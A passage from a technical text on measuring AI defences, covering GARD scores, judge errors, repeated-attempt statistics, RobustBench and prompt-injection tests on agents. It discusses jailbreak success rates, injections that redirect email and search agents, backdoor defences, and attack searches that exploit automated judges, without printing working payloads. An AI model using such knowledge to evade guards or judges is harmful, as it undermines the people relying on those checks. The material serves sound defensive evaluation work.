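Passing all the checks doesn't prove that the attack is strong. Pintor and colleagues compare their program with software testing, which finds known kinds of bug but can't show that no others exist. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise developers who treat the five warning signs as a complete test. Some defences that inject random noise hide the gradient without showing all the signs, so developers may wrongly conclude that these defences are sound.

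Most of these checks carry over to language models and agents in some form. The tester can start by running the attack on the undefended system. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded against undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, so its failure against a defended version is almost no evidence about the defence. The tester can also have the user ask for the attacker's action directly, which is roughly equivalent to giving the attack an unlimited budget. If the agent still doesn't do it, the action may be too difficult for the agent or the model may refuse it from anyone, so a failed injection isn't evidence for the defence. For a similar reason, Ma and colleagues left out AgentDojo's office tasks, where the agent completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of cases.

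Hardness inversion, in which a better-informed attacker does worse, is a warning sign in tests of agents too. When Ma and colleagues gave AutoDojo the reason each injection had failed, along with PIGuard's scores, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The model that wrote the injections had focused on getting past the filter, and the injections became less effective at directing the agent. Ma and colleagues conclude that the extra information isn't particularly helpful, but the drop also suggests that the search used it poorly.

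## Scoring a defence within one scenario

Accuracy under attack does not by itself show how much a defence helped. A classifier that gets 58% of attacked images right might have got only 10% right without its defence, or it might have got 57% because the attack was weak. DARPA's call for GARD therefore compared each defence with the same system when it is not attacked and with the same system under attack using an existing defence.

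### GARD's four accuracies and two scores

DARPA built its scores from four measurements of accuracy:

| Symbol | Attack | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | No | None |
| $P$ | Yes | None |
| $B$ | Yes | Baseline |
| $M$ | Yes | New |

The attack costs the undefended system $N-P$, and the new defence wins back $M-P$. The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the defence restores. The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) compares that recovery with the baseline's:

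$$\text{DFOM}=\frac{M-P}{N-P},\qquad \text{DIBD}=\frac{M-P}{B-P}.$$

A useless defence has a DFOM of 0 and a perfect one has a DFOM of 1. A DIBD above 1 means the new defence beats the baseline. The same formulas work for error rates, because the numerator and denominator both change sign.

Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time without an attack and 10% of the time under attack. The baseline defence raises this to 40% and the new one to 58%. Then

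$$\text{DFOM}=\frac{58-10}{90-10}=0.60,\qquad \text{DIBD}=\frac{58-10}{40-10}=1.6.$$

DARPA's targets rose with each phase of the programme. A defence had to exceed these scores:

| Phase | DFOM, all inputs | DIBD, images | DIBD, sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 100 |

The defence in the example would pass phase 1 and fail phase 2. To allow for luck in the choice of test inputs, DARPA asked for histograms of the scores over random samples of inputs, and required the targets to be "in the 90th percentile" of the results. This could mean either that 90% of the samples must reach the target or that only the best 10% must.

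### The same score from a weak attack

Now suppose the tester uses a much weaker attack on the same classifier, and it lowers accuracy only from 90% to 80%. The baseline defence raises accuracy to 82%, and the new defence raises it to 86%.

| | $N$ | $P$ | $B$ | $M$ | DFOM | DIBD | $N-M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attack | 90 | 10 | 40 | 58 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 32 |
| Weak attack | 90 | 80 | 82 | 86 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 4 |

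The DFOM is 0.60 in both cases, so it does not show that one attack did eight times as much damage as the other. The DIBD nearly doubles, but only because the baseline did so little against the weak attack. The last column, $N-M$, is the accuracy the system still loses with the new defence in place. It falls from 32 points to 4, although the defence restores the same share of the loss in both cases.

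DARPA called $N-M$ the net defence effectiveness and warned that it "can be gamed by use of a weak attack and weak defense". The call contains no such warning about DIBD, though a tester can also inflate that figure by using a weak attack or a poor baseline. DARPA recommended DIBD for judging a defence across several scenarios, reasoning that a consistent baseline accounts for how hard each scenario is to defend. This works only if the baseline is a reasonable defence in all of them.

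$N-M$ is still worth reporting because it is the loss that the system's owner will suffer. An owner who loses 32 points of accuracy may not be able to use the system, however well the defence compares with others. But the reader also needs $P$ to see how hard the attacker tried. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for automated defenders of computer networks, shows how much a raw score can depend on the attacker. The same defender averaged −187 against the benchmark's standard attacker and −1,116 against a more destructive one.

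### What the targets imply about the baseline

Dividing one score by the other gives the share of the lost accuracy that the baseline restores:

$$\frac{\text{DFOM}}{\text{DIBD}}=\frac{B-P}{N-P}.$$

A defence that just reached the final targets for sound and video would have a DFOM of 0.95 and a DIBD of 100, so the baseline would have restored 0.95% of the loss. A better defence could not raise that percentage much, because its DFOM can't exceed 1 unless the system does better under attack than it originally did without one. Within that limit, a DIBD above 100 requires a baseline that restores less than 1%. If the baseline restores 5%, a perfect defence has a DIBD of 20 and misses the target.

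DARPA may have expected very poor baselines. It noted in its call that researchers had published no physical attacks on sound systems and no defences against them, and that video methods mostly borrowed from work on still images. But even with a very poor baseline, a DIBD of 100 would be hard to measure. With $N=90$ and $P=10$, the baseline would have to score above 10% and below 10.8%. In a test with 100 recordings, the smallest possible gain is one percentage point, so the highest possible DIBD is 80.

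No DFOM or DIBD scores from GARD's own evaluations appear to be public, though the teams' final reports to DARPA may contain some. Armory does publish $N$, $P$ and $B$ for several scenarios, from which anyone can calculate how well the baselines did and what a perfect defence, with $M=N$, would have scored:

| Scenario and attack | $N$ | $P$ | $B$ | DFOM of baseline | DIBD of perfect defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
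| Overhead images, faint pattern | 93% | 6% | 40% | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Overhead images, patch | 93% | 23% | 21% | −0.03 | −35 |
| Radar and camera images, patch | 58% | 0% | 0% | 0 | Undefined |
| Video, faint changes to frames | 92% | 0% | 81% | 0.88 | 1.1 |
| Video, border covering 10% of the picture | 92% | 0% | 3% | 0.03 | 31 |

The baselines are JPEG compression for the images and video compression for the videos. Against the faint pattern, JPEG compression alone would have passed the phase 1 DFOM target. It would have failed the DIBD target because any baseline scores exactly 1 against itself. Requiring teams to meet both targets therefore kept them from qualifying with a known method.

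DIBD gives misleading or undefined scores in the other rows. When the baseline does worse than no defence, a perfect defence gets a negative score. When the baseline has no effect, calculating the score means dividing by zero. When the baseline works well, no defence can beat it by much, and a perfect defence against the faint video changes would have missed even the phase 1 target of 1.3. Armory lists fifteen results for video classification, and a perfect defence could not have reached 100 in any of them. DARPA's call suggested adversarial training as a baseline, which would have given different figures, but any very good or very bad baseline causes the same problem.

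### Whether the accuracies come from the same attack

DARPA's formulas use one symbol for the attacked system without a defence and another for the attacked system with it, as though the attack were the same in both cases. This is true of a static attack, but an adaptive attacker designs a different attack for each case, so $M-P$ reflects the change in attack as well as the defence.

The call didn't make clear which was intended. Under its terms, GARD would rely exclusively on published attacks, and inventing new ones was out of scope for the defence teams. The testbed's developers were to adapt attacks to each scenario, for example to the physical world, but the call didn't require them to adapt attacks to each defence. Armory's scenarios later listed adaptive attacks, but its baseline accuracies for overhead images come from attacks computed on the undefended model.

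Mixing scores from static and adaptive attacks can change the verdict on a defence. Suppose $N=90$ and $P=10$, and the baseline scores 40% against a static attack, which ignores the defence, but only 15% against an adaptive attack, which takes it into account. A new defence scores 40% against an adaptive attack. If the tester uses the static figure for the baseline, DIBD is $30/30=1$, and the new defence looks no better than the old one even though it faced a stricter test. With the adaptive figure, DIBD is $30/5=6$.

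Readers can make the same mistake when a table of results has gaps. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* reports two patch attacks on a detector that uses colour images of simulated streets. The scores are mean average precision, which combines missed objects and false detections into a number between 0 and 1.

| | No attack | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
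| JPEG compression | 0.74 | 0.64 | Not available |

The last cell is empty because the stronger attack needs gradients, and Armory's version of JPEG compression doesn't supply usable ones. Only the weaker attack ran on both systems, and under it compression lowered the score from 0.72 to 0.64. Comparing the lowest score in each row, 0.38 and 0.64, would misleadingly suggest that compression restores 63% of the loss, because those scores come from different attacks.

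The tester can avoid this by keeping the attacker the same and letting the attack vary. For each of $P$, $B$ and $M$, the attacker gets the same access, knowledge and budget and uses them as well as possible against that system. The tester tries both the static and the adaptive attacks and records the lowest accuracy. DFOM then measures the share of this attacker's potential damage that the defence prevents.

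### Utility

None of the four accuracies measures how well the defended system works when nobody attacks it. In Armory's satellite-image scenario, JPEG compression raised the detector's average precision under one patch attack from 0.071 to 0.094, a DFOM of 0.11. Without an attack, it lowered average precision from 0.284 to 0.232, a loss more than twice as large as the gain. If average precision could be averaged over images like accuracy, compression would improve the overall average only if more than 69% of the images were attacked.

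For backdoors, the performance lost to a defence is harder to interpret because the defence starts from a damaged model. *TARE* (2026) recommends also testing the defence on a never-poisoned twin, a comparable model without the backdoor. If a defence lowers a poisoned model's accuracy from 92% to 86% and its twin's from 92% to 87%, five of the six points lost come from the procedure itself and would have been lost even if the model had been clean.

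A defence can lower the attack success rate against an agent simply by stopping the agent from working. Suppose an email agent completes 80 of 100 ordinary requests, and injections succeed in 50 of 100 attacked requests. A developer adds a filter that deletes any message containing a link or an instruction. Injections now succeed in only 20 cases, but the agent completes only 32 ordinary requests. Both figures have fallen by 60%, which the owner could have achieved by switching the agent off at random for 60% of requests.

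This random switch is a useful baseline for any defence that reduces utility, but it cannot replace a defence, because an attacker who can try again will eventually find the agent switched on. A defence that keeps a share $u$ of the completed tasks and a share $a$ of the successful attacks does better than the switch only if $a<u$. *DoomArena* (2025), a framework for testing agents, reports results for GPT-4o on 114 tasks on an imitation of Reddit, with and without Llama Guard, a model that screens text for unsafe content. Llama Guard reduced attack success from 80.7% to 76.3% and task completion without an attack from 21.2% to 17.1%. It therefore kept 95% of the successful attacks and 81% of the completed tasks, which is worse than the switch, although both differences are small enough to be partly chance.

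*Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026) tests defences for AI search engines against attacks that plant web pages to distort the engine's answers. It runs each query on both clean and distorted material. In one extreme case, with Llama-4 as the engine's model, a guard called NeMo kept the attack success rate to 0.4% by blocking 98.4% of all queries, whether or not anyone had tampered with the material.

Another guard, Granite Guardian, made the outcome worse for 74 queries and better for only 57. In 29 of the 74, an attack that had failed without the guard succeeded at least partly with it. The guard had removed honest passages that contradicted the false claim, so the engine's remaining sources no longer disagreed. A tester who counted only how many distorted passages the guard removed could have missed this.

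### False alarms and the kinds of error

A detector that raises too many false alarms may be useless even if it catches most attacks. Suppose it catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary emails, and one email in 10,000 contains an injection. For every 10,000 emails, it will raise about 100 false alarms and 0.9 true ones. Someone who checks every alarm will find a real attack in about one of every 112, and may soon stop checking. On a test set that is half injections, about 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

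Lowering a detector's threshold to catch more attacks also raises its false positive rate. Nasr and colleagues report that many of their successful injections didn't look obviously harmful, so a detector couldn't have flagged them without flagging many more harmless texts.

False alarms can also fall mostly on one group. For poisoning scenarios, Armory measures how evenly a filter's mistakes are spread over the classes in the training data. Its traffic-sign dataset has more than 50,000 pictures in 43 classes. Wrongly discarding 2% of the pictures does little harm if the losses are spread evenly, but if all the discarded pictures come from one class of average size, the classifier loses about 86% of its examples of that sign.

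DARPA's call distinguished three kinds of error when a defence includes a detector: over-prediction, under-prediction and failure to recover from a targeted attack. DARPA planned stricter limits on missed attacks in phase 2 and on targeted ones in phase 3. A defence can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. In Armory's overhead views of simulated streets, JPEG compression reduced the detector's reports of nonexistent objects under one patch attack from 16.9 to 9.0 per image, but raised the share of real objects missed from 40% to 52%. That might help an analyst overwhelmed by false detections, but it would make a search for a missing vehicle more likely to fail.

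### Costs to the defender and the attacker

DARPA wanted separate figures for the resources needed to prepare a defence and to run it. It asked for the number of operations in the best, average and worst cases, the hours needed on standard hardware, and the energy used, which matters for small devices. Which defence takes less computing time depends on how much the owner uses the system. For example, one defence might need 1,000 extra hours on a graphics processor for training and nothing afterwards, while another adds a tenth of a second to every query. The second would need about 280 hours for ten million queries and about 2,800 for a hundred million.

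The measures DARPA listed for the attacker were the access the attack requires, the number of queries and the number of poisoned training examples. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, part of the documentation for a library of attacks, recommends measuring how an attack's effect changes with effort, such as the number of queries or the size of the change to the image.

A defence should be scored at several levels of attacker effort, because a developer could report an accurate score at one level without showing how quickly the protection weakens as attacks get stronger. In Armory's video tests, the attacker made faint changes to the frames, and the undefended classifier got every video wrong at all three strengths tested. With video compression as the defence, it classified 81% of videos correctly at the lowest strength, 47% when the permitted change doubled, and 23% when it nearly doubled again.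 The DFOM fell from 0.88 to 0.51 and then to 0.25.

### Errors by the judge

All these scores depend on a judge to decide whether each attack succeeded. For a classifier, the judge compares the model's answer with a label. According to Armory's *Measurement Overview*, comparing it with the true label measures the defence, while comparing it with the attacker's target measures the attack. These two measures can disagree about whether a defence helped. On the APRICOT photographs, JPEG compression lowered the detector's score for the attacker's false objects from 5.70% to 4.59%, which is an improvement, but it also lowered the score for real objects from 8.76% to 7.83%.

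Judging text is much harder. Many early jailbreak tests counted almost any response that wasn't a refusal as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues argued in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) that this exaggerated the danger, because jailbreaks that overcame a model's refusals often also made its answers less useful. They proposed a judge that also scores how specific and convincing the answer is.

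Judges still make systematic mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues collect several examples from earlier research. A rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often mistook a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Another judge counted responses containing only a marker for an unknown word or for the end of the text. Some jailbreaks add nonsense strings that can lead the model to ramble, and judges may mistake the rambling for compliance.

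A judge can also correctly find that a model complied with a request, even though the request was harmless. One set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Models complied with 31% to 52% of the 160 requests without any jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of the ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy.

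The effect of a judge's errors on the attack success rate follows from two numbers. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the judge will on average report

$$\text{ASR}=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

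Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable systems, each with a true attack success rate of $\alpha=0.5$, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, so it reports a success rate of 60%. On the second, it has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, so it reports 46%. Anyone who saw these results and knew only that the judge was equally accurate on both systems would wrongly conclude that the second was safer.

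The same thing can happen when a tester compares one system with and without a defence, because a defence often changes the style of the responses. False positives matter most when the defence works well. If the true success rate is 1%, the rate measured with a judge that has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 will be almost 6%.

### When the attack exploits the judge

An attacker's search tends to find the judge's mistakes, especially if the search uses the judge's score to choose between attempts. Nasr and colleagues warn that automated judges are themselves machine-learning models, which adversarial examples can fool. A search can also earn a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure, which is known as reward hacking. The search then counts a harmless response as a success.

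Repeated attempts have a similar effect even without a search. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed responses, and its mistakes are independent, a few hundred attempts at one request will almost certainly produce at least one false success. In practice the mistakes won't be independent, because a judge that wrongly accepts one response will probably accept similar ones.

Using one model to select the best attempt and another to judge it gives some protection against the judge's quirks inflating the success rate. In an experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, using two models produced only a slightly lower success rate than using the judge for both tasks. That suggests the judge's quirks added little in this case, but the two models had been trained in the same way on similar data and so may have shared many of their mistakes.

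Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none had exploited the scoring. Checking the reported successes removes false positives but can't reveal successes the judge missed, so a tester who wants to estimate the true success rate also has to check some of the reported failures.

### Correcting the rate with a hand-checked sample

Suppose an automated judge examines 1,000 attacks and reports 120 successes, or 12%. The tester draws a random sample from each group and asks a person to apply the scenario's success criterion without seeing the judge's decision:

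| Judge's decision | Attacks | Checked by hand | Real successes in sample | Estimated real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 120 | 60 | 42 | 84 |
| Failure | 880 | 200 | 4 | 17.6 |

The estimated success rate is $(84+17.6)/1000$, or about 10.2%. The judge's total was nearly right, partly because its errors offset each other. It counted about 36 failures as successes and missed about 18 successes. Its estimated TPR is $84/101.6$, or 83%, and its FPR is $36/898.4$, or 4%.

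If the tester already knows these two rates, solving the earlier equation for $\alpha$ gives the correction directly:

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

For the two systems in the example by Chouldechova and colleagues, this gives $(0.60-0.30)/(0.90-0.30)$ and $(0.46-0.16)/(0.76-0.16)$, both equal to 0.5. But the rates have to come from the same system, defence and kind of attack. Rates measured on the undefended system may not apply after a filter has changed the responses, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and jailbreak method. The formula can also produce a negative success rate if the assumed FPR is too high.

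When the defence is good, the sample of attacks that the judge labelled as failed needs to be larger. Suppose the judge labels 10 of 1,000 attacks as successful, and all 10 are real successes. If 1% of the other 990 also succeeded, the true number of successes is about 20, twice the reported number. A sample of 50 from those 990 would probably contain none of the successes the judge missed.

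## Comparing defences and models

People usually look up an attack success rate to compare it with another, either to choose between two defences or to find out whether a new model is safer than the last. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient to justify such a comparison. The two rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and each must estimate its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

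### The clinical-trial analogy

Their argument starts with a medical example. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. The difference is a fact about the patients in the trial. Saying that the treatment would help other patients is an inference, which depends on how many patients took part and how the researchers chose them. Calling the treatment superior is a judgement, which also depends on whether three-year survival is the right measure, given the side effects and the cost.

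Now suppose the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. More patients survive two years than three on any treatment, so even an enormous trial couldn't make the comparison valid. Chouldechova and colleagues find that jailbreak studies often make the same kind of mistake.

One comparison of jailbreak methods gave Generation Exploitation 392 tries and GCG only one. Generation Exploitation collects many responses under different settings and keeps the most promising. Its reported success rate on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat was 89%, compared with 31% for GCG. A fairer test would have let GCG submit 392 of the 500 suffixes it produces during its search. Without such a test, the two figures don't show which method is better.

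Two measures with the same name may not be comparable. One jailbreak study uses "Top-1" for the share of requests that at least one attack in a set can break, while another uses it for the success rate of the single best attack across all requests. If ten attacks each break a different ten of 100 requests, the first measure is 100% and the second is 10%.

Even when two rates are meant to estimate the same quantity, a poor judge can make the less safe model look safer. In one experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a jailbreak's measured success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

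They also point out that using the same procedure twice is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair comparison. To compare the risk of toxic speech in English and French, a tester needs one definition of toxic speech but different prompts for each language. If a developer has trained a new model on a benchmark's questions, the benchmark no longer measures the same thing in the old and new models.

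Comparisons between kinds of harm have a similar problem. A model may comply more often with requests about adult content than with requests about crime simply because the benchmark's adult-content requests are milder. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. The comparison would make sense if both sets of requests came from real users, because the two rates would then measure how often the model misbehaves in practice.

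### What repeated attempts do to the rate

Suppose a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time on average. If every attempt on every target has an independent 1% chance, an attacker with 100 attempts per target will break $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, of the targets. But if attempts always succeed on 1% of the targets and never on the rest, the same attacker will break only 1% of them. A test with one attempt per target can't distinguish these cases.

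Most systems will be somewhere in between. If each attempt on target $i$ succeeds independently with probability $p_i$, the expected share of $n$ targets broken within $K$ attempts is

$$\alpha_K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^K\big].$$

For a given average success rate $\bar p$, this share is lowest when each target either always or never falls, and highest when all targets are equally vulnerable:

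$$\bar p\;\le\;\alpha_K\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^K.$$

Chouldechova and colleagues show how much this matters in an experiment with 100 harmful requests and two Llama 2 chat models. They sampled 49 responses to each request under each of 49 settings. One of the settings was temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The success rate for a single response stayed at around 20%, except at the highest temperatures. At that rate, by the formula above, 49 attempts could succeed on anywhere from 20% of the requests to almost all of them.

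At low temperatures, many requests had almost no chance of success, so repeating them achieved little. At higher temperatures, more of these requests succeeded occasionally, while the chance of success fell for many others. The average success rate for a single response hardly changed, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose. Generation Exploitation had concluded that some settings made the models more vulnerable. The new experiment suggests that most of the effect came from combining random responses with many attempts.

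Repeating a plain request can work almost as well as using a sophisticated jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 supposedly forbidden requests, some harmless, from an earlier study and put each to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature, without any jailbreak. The judge marked at least one response as a success for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% with about 50 attempts, and many of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, and some of the 83% may be judge errors, which also accumulate over 50 attempts. Still, anyone who claims that a jailbreak is powerful should show that it beats asking the plain question the same number of times.

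A report therefore needs to include more than the average. It should state how many attempts the attacker had at each target and what counted as success over the whole series. It should also give the share of targets broken at several budgets, such as 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and the number of successes for each target. With those counts, a reader can work out the result for a smaller budget. If $c$ of $n$ independent attempts on a target succeeded, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ attempts would have succeeded is

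$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If attacks on a target succeed twice in 100 attempts, the estimated chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 19%. This estimate doesn't work for an attacker who learns from each failure, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed than earlier ones. Published data are seldom detailed enough for such calculations, so Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments.

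### Sampling error

Two measured rates can also differ by chance. If no attack succeeds in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is the value of $p$ for which $(1-p)^n=0.05$, or roughly $3/n$. With 300 trials, the bound is about 1%.

Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a tester needs 299 prompts without a failure to rule out a 1% rate of harmful responses with 95% confidence. AdvBench, a common set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for that but far too small for rarer failures. No failures on all 520 requests would favour a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000 by only about 1.3 to 1.

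These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 requests, each worded in ten ways, and all ten wordings of a request succeed or fail together. The tester then has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is 9.5%.

The bound also applies only to attacks drawn from the same distribution as those in the test. Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the attack method, the judge and how the tester sampled the trials, as well as on the model. An attacker who adapts doesn't draw attacks at random, and may find a wording that 300 random ones would miss. To calculate a bound for an adaptive attacker, the tester has to count each complete search as one trial. If 300 independent searches all fail, the tester can say that this search method succeeds less than about 1% of the time on such targets, but a better method might succeed more often.

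An attack can also be too strong to help with a comparison. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, an attack succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe systems and 85% of the time against safe ones. Five failures of this attack in a row are slightly weaker evidence of safety than one failure of an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe systems and 10% of the time against safe ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of image classifiers, used weaker attacks than AutoAttack because AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, which left little difference to measure. However, a small difference may be the correct result. If a determined attacker can break every model, ranking them by their resistance to a weaker attack may give a buyer false confidence.

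### Testing defences on the same cases

The best way to reduce the effect of chance without running more tests is a paired design, in which the tester runs both defences on the same goals with the same attack budget, judge and model settings. The difficulty of the goals then doesn't favour either defence.

Suppose a tester tries 200 goals against each defence, and attacks succeed on 20 against defence A and 30 against defence B. If the two sets of goals are different, the 5-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 6.5 points either way, so it could easily be chance. If the goals are the same, the tester can see which ones each defence failed on:

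| | B held | B failed |
|---|---|---|
| **A held** | 168 | 12 |
| **A failed** | 2 | 18 |

Only the 14 goals with different outcomes help rank the defences, and A did better on 12 of them. If the defences were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. The margin of error on the 5-point difference shrinks to about 3.6 points.

Pairing can't correct for a judge that makes different mistakes on the two defences, and it doesn't determine which threat model to use. Carlini and colleagues argue that anyone who claims to have broken a defence should stay within the threat model its developers stated. An attack outside that model may show that the defence has limited practical value, but it doesn't refute the developers' claim. If two developers made claims about different threat models, no single test can assess both claims fairly. A buyer should therefore test both defences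 in the scenario that matters to them, though the one that performs worse may still do what its developer promised.

Defences are harder to compare under adaptive attacks, because an equal query budget doesn't test them equally. Suppose an attacker gets 800 queries against each of two filters. One filter returns a score that guides the attacker's search, while the other returns only a yes or no. The second filter may do better in this test even if it has more weaknesses. But an attacker who spent a week finding a way around it might then need only ten queries per victim.

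Using a different attack for each defence creates the opposite problem, because the result then depends partly on how good each attack is. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues warned against ranking the twelve defences they broke. A tester can reduce the problem by allowing the same computing power and expert time for attacking each defence. The tester should also try every attack developed against one defence on the others, and score each defence by the attack that succeeds most often against it. The results should show how the success rate rises with effort. If it is still rising for one defence when testing stops, more effort could change the ranking.

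### RobustBench

Researchers who study image classifiers have made defences easier to compare by narrowing the question. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced public leaderboards that test every defence against AutoAttack under the same limits. The main leaderboard uses the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and allows a white-box attacker to change each colour value in a picture by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255.

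The leaderboards also restrict which defences can enter. A classifier must have usable gradients, must always give the same answer to the same picture, and must not run an optimisation to classify each picture. Defences that break these rules often do little more than hide the gradient, and testing them properly requires an attack designed for each one. According to the project's website, such adaptive tests are valuable but take a lot of time and "cannot be standardized", so RobustBench restricts the models instead. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the leaderboard, but they prefer reliable results for some defences to badly inflated results for all.

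AutoAttack can still overestimate a defence that follows the rules. k-Winners Take All, which keeps only the largest values in each layer, had a reported accuracy of 52.4% under attack. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and restarting its query-only attack 30 times reduced it to 7.4%. Croce and colleagues therefore added a warning that appears when the query-only attack lowers accuracy to more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result. They also accept results from outside attacks.

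In April 2026, RobustBench's main leaderboard had 98 defended models. The best classified 73.7% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 44.0% for a well-known adversarially trained model from 2018 and 0% for an undefended one. The newest entries dated from 2024, so the list may lack the latest defences, but *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still calls RobustBench the reference benchmark.

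The leaderboard provides a good example of equal treatment without equal pressure. MeanSparse, a step that developers can add to a trained model, appeared to take first place with 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack that used a smooth approximation of the added step then reduced this to 73.10%, and RobustBench now lists the model second. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, a harder set of pictures:

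| CIFAR-100 model | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest known accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained model | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| Same model with MeanSparse | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse seems to raise accuracy by about two points under the standard attack. But the model with MeanSparse is slightly worse than the one without it when compared on the lowest accuracies that RobustBench lists.

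Small differences near the top of the leaderboard may also be due to chance. With 10,000 test pictures, an accuracy of about 73% has a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.9 points, and the top two CIFAR-10 models are 0.6 points apart. Since both models classify the same pictures, a paired comparison could be more precise, but the leaderboard shows only totals.

The leaderboard ranks trained models rather than training methods. One method appears in ninth place with 67.7%, using 20 million extra synthetic pictures, and in 49th place with 57.1%, using a different network and no extra pictures. Comparing methods requires entries with the same network and training data. The leaderboard lists both for each entry, so this is sometimes possible.

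RobustBench also shows each model's accuracy on ordinary pictures, but not how much the defence reduced it. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculated this loss for 186 models from four of its leaderboards. On the main leaderboard, 41 models had a published result for exactly the same network without the defence, and the defended versions were on average 7.9 points less accurate on ordinary pictures. Across the four leaderboards, the average loss ranged from 4.0 to 14.0 points. These averages exclude about half of the 186 models, which had only an approximate match. Bunzel reports the loss alongside the accuracy under attack but doesn't combine them, because owners will differ in how much ordinary accuracy they would give up.

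### Is the narrow question worth answering?

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the standard attack in RobustBench's threat model is unrealistically strong. The attack changes images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all the altered ones, so few attacks would succeed in practice. The paper also finds that AutoAttack becomes less effective as images get larger, so results on CIFAR-10's tiny images may not hold for larger ones.

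AutoAttack doesn't try to evade detectors, which weakens the argument about detection. A classifier with a detector is a new defence, and it needs its own adaptive test before anyone can say that attacks on it would rarely succeed.

Gilmer and colleagues raised a more serious objection before RobustBench existed. Researchers had adopted small pixel changes as a toy problem because success was easy to measure, and they hoped the solutions would also work on other problems. But the best solutions amounted to training a model directly on the measure, and they didn't seem to carry over to other threat models. So a better rank on RobustBench might be of little use to someone whose attackers use stickers or rotated pictures.

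There is some evidence that robustness to attack carries over to other changes. Croce and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy under attack also tended to be more accurate on pictures with blur, noise and other natural corruptions, and on pictures from different sources. But nobody chose those changes to cause errors, so the results don't show how the models would do against a different kind of attacker. Croce and colleagues also warn that a good result on RobustBench doesn't guarantee safety in the real world, because its threat models may not represent all realistic ones.

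An agreed test still helps developers. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) complains that reviewers reject defences because some unspecified adaptive attack might break them. It asks researchers to agree on formal threat models and on what counts as an acceptable evaluation. RobustBench has done this for one small problem, so developers who enter a model know in advance how it will be tested.

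This approach would be difficult to copy for language models. *Position* (2025) argues that research on attacks and defences for these models is making no progress, and points out that a general-purpose model has no single, well-defined task to protect. An email also has no obvious equivalent of the limit of 8 steps out of 255 on changes to each pixel. A leaderboard could limit the attacker to 200 words, but a short, plausible message may do more damage than a long, strange one. A rule against defences that need tailor-made attacks could exclude the system-level defences that held up best against AutoDojo.

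### Rankings that reverse between scenarios

If a benchmark covers several scenarios, somebody has to decide how to combine the results. Consider two invented defences for an email assistant. One filters incoming messages for injected instructions. The other checks the recipient of every outgoing message. The table shows the attack success rates:

| Scenario | No defence | Filter | Recipient check |
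|---|---|---|---|
| Known injections that ask for a file | 50% | 2% | 8% |
| Injections adapted to the defence that ask for a file | 70% | 60% | 10% |
| Known injections that ask for messages to be deleted | 50% | 4% | 50% |
| Average | 57% | 22% | 23% |

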